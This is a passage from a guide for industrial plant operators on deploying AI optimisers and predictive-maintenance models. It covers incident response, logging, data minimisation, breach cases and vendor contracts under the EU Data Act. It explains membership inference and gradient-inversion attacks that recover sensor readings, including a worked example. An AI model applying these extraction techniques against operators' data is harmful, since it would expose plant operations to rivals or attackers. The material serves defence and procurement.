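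1. The shift supervisor turns off write-back and starts the fallback, without waiting for a diagnosis.
2. Staff check the equipment with measurements that don't pass through the AI.
3. The security team closes the suppliers' remote access and copies the server's memory and files before anybody restarts it.
4. The station asks each supplier, in writing, to preserve its logs.
5. The engineers look for the cause, and restore the AI only from a copy they trust.

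CISA recommends deciding in advance which systems to disconnect, when, and who may do it. For example, an operator might shut a process down if an intruder has reached the safety network, but keep it running if the only compromised machine is an engineering workstation that is already disconnected. A compromised optimiser at the station falls between these cases, because the plant can keep running safely once write-back is off, provided the safety system is unaffected. CISA advises reviewing such plans every quarter and testing them every year. MeriTalk reports that Mischa Beckett of the contractor GDIT recommended hour-long tabletop exercises as a cheap first step. The missing bearing warning would make a good scenario if the vendor agreed to take part.

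The station can depend less on the vendor by keeping its own log of what it sent and received. An optimiser that sends a command every five minutes sends 105,120 a year. If each record takes a kilobyte, including the inputs, output, version and check results, a year's log needs only about 105 megabytes. CISA adds that the AI's identity in the logs should differ from that of any person or ordinary machine. Otherwise nobody could tell whether the model chose a setpoint or somebody typed it in from the same server.

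Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* (2026) describes a US federal baseline of keeping logs for six months in searchable form and a year in retrievable form. That should cover most intrusions but not slow damage. If tubes wear out three years early, the engineers will want to see every setpoint since the optimiser started, so the station should keep those for as long as it keeps the boiler. The guidance, which was written for federal agencies but is also offered to infrastructure operators, classes AI outputs as derived data, not authoritative records of events. If the model logs a bearing as healthy, the entry is evidence only of what the model predicted, and engineers need the raw vibration readings to judge the bearing's condition.

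MeriTalk reports that workshop participants saw a tension between preserving prompts, outputs and records of tool use for investigators and protecting the sensitive information in them. The logs from the station's predictive models are mostly numbers, but the assistant's prompts could contain much of the plant's maintenance history.

### Retirement

An AI system can still have a working password after people stop using it. When the station retires the optimiser, the engineers should run the plant on the table of setpoints for several weeks before removing the server, in case something else depends on the optimiser. A monthly efficiency report might take its figures from it, for example. CISA tells operators to keep an inventory of AI components and of whatever relies on them, and the record of what relies on them is most useful at this stage.

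To remove the optimiser's access, the security team then deletes its account in the control system, the supplier's accounts on the jump host, the firewall rules and the stored credentials. The control engineers remove the requested setpoint from the PLC's program, or at least make it read-only. Somebody should then try to send a command from the old server's network address and confirm that it fails.

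Retiring the generator model requires changing habits more than equipment. If the planners extended the inspection interval from six months to a year because they trusted the model's warnings, they have to return it to six months before the warnings stop. The operator should also close the export from the historian itself.

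## What operational data reveals and how to limit what vendors receive

Closing the export from the historian stops new readings from leaving the station, but the vendor may still hold years of old readings, several backups and a model trained on them. How much harm these could do depends on what the operator sent.

### Engineering configuration data and process data

CISA tells operators to prioritize two kinds of OT data. Engineering configuration data covers a plant's design and control: network diagrams, asset lists, control logic, schematics and safety documents. Process data, which CISA calls ephemeral, consists of measurements such as temperature, flow, pressure and voltage.

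At the fictional station, the PLC's program is engineering configuration data. It contains the limits on the optimiser's requests and the addresses of the values that move the spray valve, so an intruder who has read it knows what to change and how far he can go before something stops him. The AI agents in the PLCBench experiments had no such information, and many never managed to read valid data. A copy of the program and a network diagram would have shortened their search.

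These documents stay useful to a thief for years. The station can replace a stolen password the same afternoon, but it won't rewire its control network because a diagram has leaked, so a diagram from 2026 may still be mostly accurate in 2036.

A vendor that receives a generator's voltage and current readings for a model that detects electrical faults can also use them to calculate the station's output minute by minute. A three-phase generator's output is √3 × voltage × current × power factor, so at 20,000 volts, 12,000 amps and a power factor of 0.9, it is about 374 megawatts. An electricity trader would pay for that information. The same readings show when the station starts up, how it runs on Sundays and perhaps which shift overrides the automatic controls most often. Data from a chemical plant reveals more, because the flows and temperatures over one batch are close to a recipe for the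 product.

CISA warns that a model trained on process data may store the data statistically and so keep it accessible for longer. Deleting the original readings doesn't necessarily remove what the model learned from them.

The two kinds of data are often exported together. A historian might label a measurement BLR1-SH2-TT104, from which an engineer can tell that it comes from temperature transmitter 104 on the second superheater of boiler 1. An export with 400 such labels amounts to a partial asset list. The station can replace the labels with random codes before exporting the data and keep the key on site.

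The vendor's predictions are sensitive too. A list of the generators likely to fail next month across its 300 customers would interest a trader and help anyone planning to black out a region.

### Thefts from contractors

Plant documents have appeared in ransomware leaks for years. Industrial Cyber's *Mandiant reveals that multifaceted extortion leaks represent a risk* describes a 2022 study of such leaks by the security company Mandiant. Criminals had posted more than 3,000 leaks in 2021, about 1,300 of them from industrial organisations likely to use OT. Mandiant examined roughly 70 leaks and found useful OT documents in one in seven. B2B Cyber Security reports that the finds included PLC project backups from a train manufacturer and some staff passwords from a hydroelectric operator.

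Mandiant's sample doesn't really support applying the one-in-seven rate to all 1,300 leaks from that year, which would mean about 185 contained such documents. Mandiant chose leaks partly from file listings and the thieves' own comments, which probably raised the share, and then searched each one only superficially, which lowered it. The company also noted that earlier attackers had used this sort of information, including those behind the Ukrainian power cuts of 2015 and 2016.

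The most serious recent case concerns Kudankulam, India's largest nuclear power plant. The Straits Times' *Files relating to India’s largest nuclear power plant Kudankulam exposed* (2026) carries a Reuters report that the ransomware group World Leaks had posted nearly 19,000 files connected with the plant. They came from Reliance Group, a contractor, and included what appeared to be:

- blueprints of ventilation and cooling systems for two units under construction
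- the floor layout of a control room
- supplier lists and inspection records
- an insurance policy against terrorism

Reliance confirmed a "partial breach" of a server that another company, Yotta, hosted for it. Reuters could not verify that the files were authentic.

The plant's operator replied that the files concerned only conventional support facilities, not nuclear safety or security systems. The News Minute's *NPCIL cyber attack explained* adds that these facilities are comparable to those in thermal power stations. That may reassure people worried about a reactor, but such facilities make up nearly all of a gas-fired station.

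According to The Indian Express' *Kudankulam files on the dark web*, the cache held more than 858,000 files. About 2% related to the plant, so the thieves may not have been looking for a power plant. Some of the plant's documents dated from 2016, and a contractor that deleted old project files would have had fewer to lose. Yotta said it noticed suspicious activity on 29 May, ended it immediately and prevented the suspected ransomware from running. Blocking ransomware keeps a server usable but does not protect files that have already been copied, and the files were online by 11 June.

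The other case from 2026 is less certain. ITPro's *Hacker offering US engineering firm data online after alleged breach* reports that in January a criminal offered 139 GB of engineering data for 6.5 bitcoin, a little under $600,000. The seller claimed to have taken 892 files from Pickett and Associates, a Florida engineering firm, about power lines and substations belonging to three US utilities. Many were aerial laser surveys. TechRadar's *Hackers claim breach of engineering firm* reports that Pickett declined to comment and that Duke Energy, whose Florida utility was one of the three, said it was investigating. Some of this material is less secret than one might assume from the price, because anybody with a drone can photograph a power line, but a complete survey would save an attacker months of work.

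Neither case involved an AI supplier, but the generator model's data follow the same route as the Kudankulam files, from an operator to a vendor and on to a host that the operator has no contract with. Limiting what vendors hold doesn't protect against direct theft, and some attackers evidently want both kinds of data. Dragos, an industrial security company, describes a newly identified group, AZURITE, that targets engineering workstations and takes network diagrams, alarm data and process information to develop later attacks.

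### Exposure without a break-in

A vendor can expose an operator's data even while following the contract. If the OT vendor retrains the generator model every month on all its customers' readings, the station's data helps improve a product that its rivals also use. CISA notes that operators may object to such training because the data can include intellectual property, and it suggests a data usage policy. That policy belongs in the contract.

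Foreign law can also expose an operator's data. CISA warns that companies based abroad are subject to their governments' laws and may have to follow directions that go against the operator's interests. Keeping the data on a server in the operator's own country reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because the company is still subject to foreign law. Operators can protect backups by encrypting them with a key that only they hold, but this doesn't work for a model in the ordinary cloud, which has to read the data to make a prediction.

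Staff can also send out documents themselves. An engineer who can't work out why a valve sticks may paste the PLC's program into a public chatbot, giving engineering configuration data to a company the operator has never dealt with. Food Engineering cites a 2025 IBM survey in which 20% of respondents reported a breach linked to "shadow AI", AI tools that employees use without approval. The survey covered all industries, so it doesn't show how often plant documents were involved.

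A Yokogawa consultant quoted in the same article recommends monitoring for large data transfers. This would catch someone copying the historian but could miss a PLC program of a few hundred lines, which takes up perhaps 20 kilobytes. An approved assistant that runs on the station's own computers would probably help more, since the engineer still needs an answer about the valve.

### What someone can extract from a model

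A model usually makes slightly smaller errors on its training records than on similar new records. In a membership inference attack, an attacker uses this difference to work out whether particular records were in the training data.

Johansson, Olsson and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Risks in Time Series Forecasting*, tested attacks that infer whether a record was in a model's training data, using models that forecast brain signals and electricity use. The more accurate of the two electricity models had an average error about 20% lower on its training sites than on unfamiliar ones. The attacker first trains "shadow" models (64 in this study) on similar data and compares their errors on records that were and weren't in their training sets. The attacker then gives the target model a record and checks which pattern its error fits. This doesn't require access to the target model's internals,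 but the attacker must know how its developers trained it and already have the record.

A single record gives only weak evidence that its source was in the training data, but evidence from records of the same source adds up. If each record raises the odds of membership by 1%, 1,000 independent records multiply the odds by about 21,000. Neighbouring sensor readings are far from independent, so the real gain is smaller. Even so, attacks that used all of one person's brain recordings often identified every person in the training data with no false positives.

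The attacks worked less well on electricity use, where different users' routines overlap and the readings were hourly instead of every 4 milliseconds. (Many of these users were probably businesses, although the paper calls them households, because they consumed far more than a home does.) Vibration readings from a generator are probably more like the brain signals, because they are detailed and specific to one machine. But each model in the study was trained on data from only 20 people or sites, and Johansson and colleagues found that the risk grows as that number shrinks, so the risk is lower for a vendor with 300 generators.

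An outsider who learned that the station's readings were in the training data would find out little more than that the station is a customer. The attack may be more useful to the operator, which could use it to check whether a vendor had broken a promise not to train on its data. The operator already has the records, but it would need an auditor with data from similar generators to train the shadow models.

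Reconstruction attacks go further and recover the readings themselves. The best evidence for time series concerns federated learning, in which each plant trains a copy of the model on its own computers and sends the vendor only the changes to the model. The vendor averages the changes from all plants and sends back an improved model. The readings never leave the plant, but the vendor can sometimes reconstruct them from these changes.

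Suppose the last step of a model predicts vibration as 1 × h + 1, where h is a number that the earlier steps calculate from the sensor data. For one example, h is 3, so the model predicts 4.0 mm/s, but the true value is 4.6. With squared error, the gradient (the direction and size of the correction) is 2 × (4.0 − 4.6) = −1.2 for the constant and −1.2 × 3 = −3.6 for the multiplier. The plant sends these two numbers to the vendor, which divides −3.6 by −1.2 to get h = 3. The vendor then calculates the prediction of 4.0 from its own copy of the model and subtracts half of −1.2 to get 4.6, the plant's exact reading.

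*TS-Inverse* (Meijer, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used this calculation and a search for the remaining inputs to attack models that forecast electricity demand and air quality. With one type of neural network and a single training example, the attack recovered a day of 15-minute electricity readings with an error of about 0.08, on a scale from 0 (a perfect copy) to 2. It recovered the following day's readings almost exactly.

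Averaging several examples into one update makes the attack harder. With four examples, the error for the first day rose to 0.52, but it fell to 0.14 when the attacker also used similar data to estimate which values were plausible. Recurrent networks, which discard part of their input as they process it, were harder to attack. Meijer and colleagues assumed a server that follows the training protocol but inspects the updates for private data, and whose operator knows the model's design and the training settings. A vendor running its own federated system would know both.

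The finished generator model reveals much less at a time because it answers each query with one probability. An assistant trained on the station's manuals would be a greater concern because it might repeat a passage word for word.

### Comparing the defences

| Defence | What it protects | What stays exposed | Cost in accuracy | Work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending less | Whatever the station withholds | Whatever it still sends | None to large, depending on the sensor | Low: shorten the export list and retest |
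| Aggregating | Short events and minute-by-minute output | Daily and seasonal patterns | Small for slow faults, large for brief ones | Low |
| Local hosting | Readings, from the vendor and its host | Error reports and support sessions | None at first, but the model ages without updates | High for the station |
| Federated learning | Raw readings | Updates that the vendor may be able to reverse | Often small, larger if the plants differ a lot | High for both sides |
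| Confidential computing | Data in use, from the cloud host | Whatever the vendor's own program sends out | None | Moderate to high, mostly for the vendor |
| Differential privacy | Each record's influence on the trained model | Readings the vendor holds before training | Grows with a stricter guarantee or fewer records | High, and needs specialists |

Sending the vendor less data is the only one of these measures that protects against every route of disclosure, since nobody can steal, subpoena or extract data the vendor never had. But it is hard to know which measurements the model can do without. The station has had too few failures to test this itself, so the vendor should remove one measurement at a time and check, on records from its whole fleet, how many failures the model then misses.

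Averaging data before sending it to a vendor can hide brief changes. If vibration stays at 3 mm/s for 59 minutes and jumps to 9 mm/s for one, the hourly average is only 3.1 mm/s. If the station sends the maximum and standard deviation along with the average, the vendor can still detect the jump while receiving 3 numbers instead of 60.

Operators can also delay the data they send to vendors by a day, with little effect on the generator model. A day-old output figure is worth much less to an electricity trader than a live one.

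Local hosting gives strong protection, and CISA advises operators to ask whether a product can run on site. The vendor may refuse because a customer could copy the model. Even if it agrees, someone should check the error reports the software sends to the vendor, which may contain the readings the operator wanted to keep private.

In confidential computing, a processor keeps a program's memory encrypted and isolated from the rest of the machine. It also produces a signed statement identifying the running program, which the station can check before releasing its data. An administrator at the cloud host, or a government that orders the host to hand over the memory, should get only unreadable data. The protection depends on the processor, and researchers have repeatedly found flaws in such hardware. Confidential computing also doesn't stop the vendor's approved program from saving every reading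 to an ordinary disk. The station would need someone to inspect that program and reinspect it after each update.

### Differential privacy and the choice of a record

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect a result. The developer adds random noise during training, so the same data can produce many different models. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record, and let S be any set of possible outcomes. The training method M has differential privacy with parameter ε if

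P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S)

for every such pair of datasets and every S. With ε = 1 the factor is e, or about 2.7. If some outcome has a 10% chance without the station's record, its chance with the record is at most 27%. The rule also holds with the datasets swapped, so the chance is at least 3.7%.

This limits membership inference directly. An attacker who accepts a 1% rate of false accusations can correctly identify at most 2.7% of the records in the training data. Perfect detection of the kind that Johansson and colleagues achieved would be impossible if the guarantee covered each person's whole set of recordings. (Methods for training neural networks usually meet a slightly weaker definition, which adds a tiny extra probability to the bound.)

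A differential privacy guarantee depends on what counts as a record. In a customer database a record is normally one person, but a sensor stream has no such natural unit. If the vendor counts each one-minute reading as a record, ε = 1 means that changing one minute of data can change the probability of any output by at most a factor of e. For an hour of 60 readings, that limit rises to e^60, or about 10^26, which is too large to give meaningful protection. The guarantee therefore can't hide a station's start-up, which lasts several hours.

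Developers often cut a stream into overlapping windows, which makes the problem worse. Johansson and colleagues turned 15,000 readings into 14,881 windows of 120 readings each. Most readings therefore appear in 120 windows, so a guarantee with ε = 1 for each window doesn't protect even one reading.

A record should include everything the vendor needs to hide, so to hide how the station operates, the vendor has to treat the generator's entire history as one record. It also has to count how often it releases a model. If it retrains every month with ε = 1, the parameters can add up to 12 over a year, which raises the factor e^ε to about 160,000. An operator that sees "ε = 1" in a brochure should ask what counts as one record and what period the figure covers.

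Protecting whole generators takes more noise. For a simple average or count, the noise is usually proportional to the most one record can change the result, divided by ε. Suppose a vendor publishes the average vibration of 300 generators, each between 0 and 10 mm/s. One generator can change the average by at most 10/300, or 0.03 mm/s, so the noise hardly matters. With only 10 generators, one generator could change it by 1 mm/s, and noise on that scale would make the figure useless.

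Noise obscures rare failures the most. If each generator can add at most one failure to a count, noise for ε = 1 moves the count by more than one about 37% of the time. A total of 30 failures is still useful after a change that small, but with only three failures of an unusual type, the vendor may no longer be able to tell whether the type exists.

### The case for pooled data

Those rare failures are also the vendor's best argument for collecting data from many customers. If a generator fails once in ten years, 300 generators give about 30 failures a year. If a tenth of these come from a loose winding, the vendor sees three a year, while a station with one generator sees one in a century. The station could not learn the warning signs of a loose winding from its own historian, however carefully it kept the data. A new customer benefits from the shared data from the first day. So does a station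 that refuses to share its own, which may seem unfair to the customers who do.

This is a strong argument for pooling records of failures, but a weaker one for collecting every reading from every plant indefinitely, because most readings describe healthy machines on ordinary days. The station could send detailed readings for the 90 days before a failure and for another 90 days of normal running. At one failure in ten years, the vendor would receive about 5% of the station's readings but nearly all of the station's information about failures.

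A vendor can fairly object that it also needs data from healthy equipment to measure false warnings, but the station can count those itself and report the number. The vendor can also fairly object that 90 days of data may miss a fault that develops over a year, which may justify a longer period for some types of fault.

Local hosting works with this arrangement because the vendor can train on pooled failures and send each customer the finished model. Confidential computing also works if the customers agree on the program. Federated learning suits vendors whose customers refuse to share any readings, but a plant's update may stand out in the month its generator fails, so the vendor should combine updates without being able to see any single one. Differential privacy for whole generators works for common faults in a large fleet. For a fault with three known examples, the customers must choose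 between fully protecting those three plants and learning from them.

### The generator model's data

The station's vendor runs the model in the cloud and needs some data every day, so the station can't send data only after a failure. It should probably combine a short export list, hourly summaries and a day's delay. It should also ask for confidential computing, but can accept the product without it. Before the station agrees to the reduced export, the vendor should retest the model on fleet records cut down in the same way. If the model then misses noticeably more failures, the station can start by restoring the most useful measurement.

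The station should also ask the vendor to keep its AI team's data separate from its controls team's files. The vendor made the control system and may already have the PLC's program and network diagrams from installing it. If these were kept with the generator's readings, a thief could take both at once.

| Data | Why the model needs it | What the station sends | What it withholds |
|---|---|---|---|
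| Vibration | Shows bearing and shaft faults | Hourly average, maximum and standard deviation, a day late | Minute-by-minute readings, except around a failure |
| Bearing and winding temperatures | Show friction and electrical faults | Hourly average and maximum, a day late | Minute-by-minute readings, except around a failure |
| Voltage and current | Show electrical faults and the load | Imbalance between the three phases, and the load in steps of 10% | Exact values, from which the vendor could calculate output |
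| Maintenance records | Tell the model what failed and when | Date, part and a fault code | Technicians' names and free-text notes |
| Readings around a failure | Teach the model about rare faults | 90 days before the failure and 90 normal days, after review | The rest of the detailed history |
| Sensor labels | Keep each series separate | Random codes | The key to the codes |
| Planned outages | Explain why the machine stopped | A "not running" mark, afterwards | Future dates |
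| Network diagrams, PLC programs, safety documents | Not needed | Nothing | Everything |
| The model's predictions | Planners use them; the vendor checks its accuracy | Whether each warning proved right | Permission to share them with anyone else |

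## Choosing a vendor and writing the contract

The OT vendor will accept limits on the generator model's data more readily before the station signs the contract than afterwards. The same is true of most other things an operator wants, such as log files and an off switch. The operator should therefore draft its terms while several bidders are still competing for the work.

### Questions for bidders

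*Secure by Demand* (2025), a guide for OT buyers that CISA wrote with 11 partner agencies, lists 12 things to look for in a product. It warns that attackers tend to target particular products rather than companies, because one weakness can let them into many plants. The table covers eight of the 12, and its last column combines the guide's suggestions with checks the station could make itself.

| Element | Question for the vendor | Evidence that answers it |
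|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Can the operator maintain the product without the vendor? Does the warranty allow added security equipment? | The warranty's text; a restore from backup with no vendor staff present |
| Protection of data | Does the vendor share or sell the product's data? | A diagram of data flows; a list of recipients |
| Logging | Does the basic version log logins, changes and errors? | A sample log in an open format; a price list with no charge for logging |
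| Open standards | Can another maker's product replace this one? | An exported configuration that a rival product can read |
| Secure controls | Does the product refuse commands that create a known danger? | A test on the operator's own bench |
| Threat modelling | Which attacks did the designers consider? | The threat model, with the protections it assumes |
| Vulnerability management | How does the vendor handle reported flaws? | Past advisories with dates; a bill of materials |
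| Upgrades and patches | How long will free security fixes continue? | A published end-of-support date; results of compatibility tests |

The other four are configuration management, secure default settings, secure communications and strong authentication. CISA's *Secure by Demand Fact Sheet* (2025) condenses the questions into a form that a buyer could attach to a request for bids.

A vendor that has published no flaws may never have looked for any, so 20 advisories with a prompt fix for each are a better sign. A threat model is poor if it relies entirely on keeping intruders off the plant network, and CISA tells buyers to avoid products that depend on this. The support period should cover the time the product will be in use. If the station expects to run its control system for 15 years and the AI supplier promises five years of fixes, the operator should budget for two replacements of the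 optimiser or plan to go back to its table of setpoints.

The buyer's guide covers OT products in general and has no questions about AI. In its later AI guidance, CISA tells operators to get explicit details of a product's AI features, including where the models are hosted and whether the product can work without the vendor's cloud. The station should also ask each bidder who trained the base model and whether the bidder trains on customers' data.

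A weighted score can hide a serious gap in a bid. If logging counts for 10% of the total, a product with no logs loses only that 10% and may still win on price. The operator should instead treat anything it would need on the day of an incident as pass or fail.

### Rights under the EU Data Act

If the station is in the EU, the *Data Act* (2023) covers data from its control system. The act has applied since 12 September 2025 to data from connected products, which are items that collect data about their use or surroundings and can transmit it. Industrial machinery is one of the act's examples. The operator, as the control system's owner, is the "user", and the OT vendor, which receives the readings, is probably a "data holder".

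The operator has a right to the readings. If it can't get them directly from the product, the vendor has to supply them free of charge, without undue delay and at the same quality the vendor gets. Where feasible, the vendor must supply them continuously and in real time. A contract can't remove this right to the operator's detriment.

The operator can also have the readings sent to another company. This could help the station with its optimiser, because the OT vendor may sell a rival product and be reluctant to help. The AI supplier may use the readings only for purposes agreed with the operator, and must erase them when it no longer needs them, unless the operator agrees otherwise. The Act bars it from using them to develop a competing control system, but not a competing service.

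The vendor may use non-personal readings only under a contract with the operator, and even then it may not use them to learn about the operator's finances, assets or production methods in a way that could undermine the operator's position in its markets. For example, an OT vendor that also traded electricity could not use the generator's readings to bid against the station. It is less clear whether a vendor that sees a bearing failing may quote a higher price for the repair, because the Act refers to markets in which the user is active, and the station sells electricity, not bearings. The contract should explicitly prohibit the vendor from using the readings to raise its repair prices.

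The vendor can refuse to share trade secrets if the two sides can't agree on how to keep them confidential, or if the operator breaks that agreement. In exceptional circumstances it may refuse even with protections in place, if it can show that disclosure is highly likely to cause it serious economic damage. The two sides may also agree to restrict access that could undermine the product's legal security requirements and seriously affect people's health, safety or security. The vendor must notify a national authority whenever it refuses on any of these grounds, so it can't just cite "cybersecurity" in vague terms.

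These exceptions mostly protect the vendor's secrets. Protection for the operator's secrets, such as how it runs the boiler, depends on the contract and on the rules against unfair terms.

Under the Act, an unfair term about data is not binding if one company imposed it on another. A term counts as imposed if the customer tried to negotiate it and couldn't influence it, and the company that supplied the term has to prove that it wasn't imposed. A term that excludes liability for gross negligence is always unfair. The Act presumes a term unfair if it lets the vendor use commercially sensitive data in a way that significantly harms the customer's legitimate interests, or if it stops the customer from getting a copy of its data. These rules don't cover the price, the main subject of the contract or liability unrelated to data, so they would not affect a cap on damages for a burst pipe.

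They apply to contracts signed after 12 September 2025. From 12 September 2027, they will also cover older contracts that have no end date or run until at least January 2034. Long support agreements for control systems may well fall into that group.

Makers of connected products placed on the market after 12 September 2026 must also design them so that users can access the data easily and securely by default. A control system installed in 2015 doesn't have to meet this requirement, but the operator can still ask for any data the vendor can readily obtain from it. Most small manufacturers are exempt from both duties.

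The station's two AI systems probably have different statuses under the Act. A digital service counts as a "related service" if it adds to or adapts a product's functions, for example by sending it commands, as the optimiser does. Analytics that send nothing back to the product don't count, which seems to exclude the generator model. Before signing, the provider of a related service has to tell the customer, among other things, how much data it will collect, how long it will keep the data, what it will use it for and whether third parties will get it. The OT vendor may have no legal duty to volunteer this information about the generator model, so the operator should ask for it.

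### Derived data and trained models

The Act's right of access covers raw readings and readings cleaned up to make them usable. It doesn't cover information that a company derives from them through substantial further investment, particularly with proprietary algorithms. The right therefore covers a vibration reading of 6 mm/s, but probably not a prediction of a 12% chance of failure next month. If the station wants to keep its old predictions after the subscription ends, it needs a contract term that allows this.

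The Act doesn't mention trained models in this context, but a model seems even further from a raw reading than a prediction is. An operator therefore probably can't demand a copy of a model just because the operator's readings helped train it. Training is still a use of the readings, so the vendor needs a contract that permits it.

One possible exception is that a company that received data at the user's request and used them for an unauthorised purpose may have to stop using any "derivative data or services" based on them. That wording looks broad enough to cover a trained model. The remedy is available where there is a serious risk of significant harm, or where it would not be disproportionate. It applies to recipients such as the AI supplier, but doesn't clearly apply to the original data holder. The operator therefore needs a contract clause covering an OT vendor that breaks its promise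 not to train on the station's readings, because the vendor might not otherwise have to withdraw the model.

### Pending changes and model terms

The Data Act may soon change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to EU digital law. According to Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, they do not appear to reopen the core rules on access to data from connected products. The main dispute affecting plants is over trade secrets. The June 2026 draft in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) would let a data holder refuse to disclose trade secrets if it showed a high risk that they would reach companies in countries with weak protection.

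In a statement published by SP ČR (2026), the Czech industry confederation, business groups asked for the Act to go further and exclude trade secrets altogether, because proving economic harm case by case is burdensome and uncertain. The Czech government took nearly the opposite view in comments held by the Council of the EU, arguing that the draft would make the exemptions widely applicable and so undermine the Act's main principles. The government's objection seems stronger for operators. Almost any reading from a complicated machine could reveal something about its design, so a general exclusion would let a vendor refuse most requests.

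Member governments agreed their common position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* says the position would strengthen protection against leaks to countries outside the EU and allow disclosure only after the vendor and the user have taken all necessary confidentiality measures. The European Parliament must adopt its own position before negotiations can begin, and the present rules apply until the two sides agree. A station that wants to send its control-system readings to an AI supplier outside the EU should still prepare for more refusals.

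The Act also required the Commission to recommend model contract terms on data access and use by September 2025, along with standard clauses for cloud contracts. These non-binding texts can save a small operator some legal fees, and a vendor may find it awkward to reject wording that the Commission recommends. But the Act requires them to cover only data and cloud services, so they probably won't address model updates or harmful setpoints.

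### Where contract alone decides

An operator outside the EU may have no comparable law. The contract then has to create rights that the Data Act would otherwise supply.

| Matter | Under the Data Act | With no comparable law |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the readings | Vendor supplies it free | Operator gets what the contract promises |
| Vendor's own use of the readings | Needs a contract, and may not harm the operator's market position | Depends on the contract and any general law on confidentiality |
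| Sending readings to a rival supplier | Operator can require it | Vendor can refuse or charge unless the contract gives the right |
| Unfair data terms that the vendor imposed | Not binding | Often binding once signed |
| Ownership and deletion of trained models | Mostly left to the contract | Left to the contract |

The safest approach for a company with plants in several countries is to write the Act's main rights into every contract. The vendor already has to honour them for its European customers, so it can't easily argue that they are impractical.

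### Clauses that are easier to settle

The station can attach its task tables to each contract, so that every supplier accepts the tasks in its own column. There is usually a fairly obvious compromise on six other clauses.

| Clause | What the operator wants | Likely objection | Workable compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location and storage | Data stay encrypted in named countries | Support staff work in several countries | Storage in named countries; staff elsewhere view data only in logged sessions |
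| Bill of materials | A full list with every release | It reveals suppliers and trade secrets | A confidential copy that describes datasets by type, without other customers' names |
| Notice of security flaws | Immediate notice of every flaw | Details could help attackers before a fix exists | Prompt confidential notice with a workaround; details once the fix is ready |
| Switching AI off | The operator can disable any AI feature without stopping the plant | The promised savings depend on the feature | The operator may always switch it off; the savings guarantee pauses meanwhile |
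| Working without the vendor's cloud | An on-site model keeps running through any outage | The vendor has to check licences | The model runs for 90 days without contact and gives 30 days' warning before it stops |
| Audit | The operator may inspect the vendor at any time | Hundreds of customers can't all inspect, and each would see others' data | A yearly independent report for all customers; a separate audit after an incident |

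The clause on location should also cover the cloud host. The Data Act requires cloud providers to publish which country has jurisdiction over their infrastructure. They must also tell a customer before complying with a foreign authority's request for its data, except where secrecy is needed for law enforcement. But the host's customer is the OT vendor, so the station hears about a request only if the vendor has promised to pass the notice on. The same applies to audits and logs. The vendor should accept responsibility for its host and include matching terms in its contract with the host.

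CISA recommends specifying the conditions for disabling or enabling AI features, with the operator in control. A vendor could turn a disabled feature back on in a routine update, so the contract should also require the operator's consent before the vendor re-enables a feature.

Some operators ask vendors to deposit a copy of the model with a third party, which releases it if the vendor goes out of business. This can work for the optimiser if the deposit includes the scaling program, the installation instructions and the licence key, because a model file alone may be useless. An operator should try installing from the deposit once to check that it works. For a large cloud service like the generator model, the deposit is probably not worth the money, since the station lacks the staff and fleet records to keep the model up to date.

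### Permitted uses and training

The station wants the vendor to use its readings only for predictions about the station's own generator. The vendor will argue for pooling data across customers, and that argument is strong for data from failures but weaker for data from ordinary days. As a compromise, the station's data plan lets the vendor train only on the 90 days before each failure and on 90 days of normal running.

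The clause also has to define the data. Vendors sometimes exclude "aggregated" or "anonymised" data from the customer's protections, so an hourly average of the station's output might no longer count as the station's data. The Data Act's preamble contains a better test, under which a vendor may pass on derived data if nobody can identify or work out the original readings from them. A contract in any country could use that condition.

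An operator can also ask for payment. A vendor that gets a rare failure record has something it can sell to 299 other customers, and the Data Act's preamble expressly allows proportionate compensation. A discount on the subscription may be easier to get than cash.

### Notice of improper advice

CISA calls on AI vendors to disclose any sign of improper advice. A vendor that took this literally would send a notice for every false warning across 300 generators, and the station's planners would soon stop reading the notices. The vendor may also fear that each notice will be used against it in court.

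The contract can set different reporting rules for isolated errors and for patterns. The vendor reports ordinary false warnings and missed failures once a quarter, as totals for the whole fleet. If it finds a condition under which the model is unreliable for more than one customer, it tells all of them within three working days. For example, the model might miss failing bearings when a generator runs below 40% load. The station could then inspect the bearing by hand before its next period at low load. The clause can also state that a notice is not an admission of liability. The operator gives up little by agreeing to this, and the vendor has one less reason to withhold a notice.

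Three days is too long to wait for notice of a problem with the optimiser. A supplier that learns of a harmful setpoint at another plant should telephone the control room the same day, and the contract should give the number to call.

### Approval of model updates

The station wants to approve every change to the optimiser and to stay on an old version for as long as it likes. If every customer did the same, a supplier with monthly releases could have dozens of versions in service and would have to fix each security flaw in all of them. A supplier might reasonably refuse these terms or charge a lot for them.

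Two long-support releases a year would be more manageable. If the supplier supports each for 18 months, it maintains three at a time, and the station has that long to test and install a replacement. The supplier can still offer monthly versions to customers who want them. Each long-support release should come with its test results and a preview copy. If the station rejects a release because it fails the wear limit, the supplier should correct it or refund the unused part of the fee.

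Urgent security fixes need their own rule. The supplier may ask the station to install a fix quickly but may not install anything itself. If the station hasn't finished testing the fix by the supplier's deadline, it disconnects the optimiser and uses the table. This protects the supplier from blame for an unfixed flaw without giving it control of the boiler.

For the generator model, the contract need only require two weeks' notice of each update and a version number on every prediction.

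### Logs after an incident

After a missed bearing failure, the station needs records that only the vendor and its hosting company may have. They will object to the cost and to sharing files that also contain other customers' details.

The burden on the vendor is small if the clause covers only records about the station. One prediction a day comes to 365 a year, so even a detailed log would fit on a memory stick. Records of who logged in to the host's computers are harder to separate, so the vendor can provide an edited copy or let an independent investigator see the originals. The vendor should keep records for at least a year, and predictions for longer. When the station reports an incident, the vendor should stop automatic deletion within 24 hours and hand over the station's records within five working days.

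In the buyer's guide, CISA says logging should not be a paid extra and lists what each log entry should contain, including a timestamp, source address, the account involved and an event description. The station can copy that list into the contract.

### Liability caps

Suppose the generator model costs $200,000 a year, and a failed generator costs the station $8 million in repairs and lost output. The vendor's standard terms limit its liability to one year's fees. If the model misses a failure, the station can recover at most 2.5% of its loss, even if the vendor was careless.

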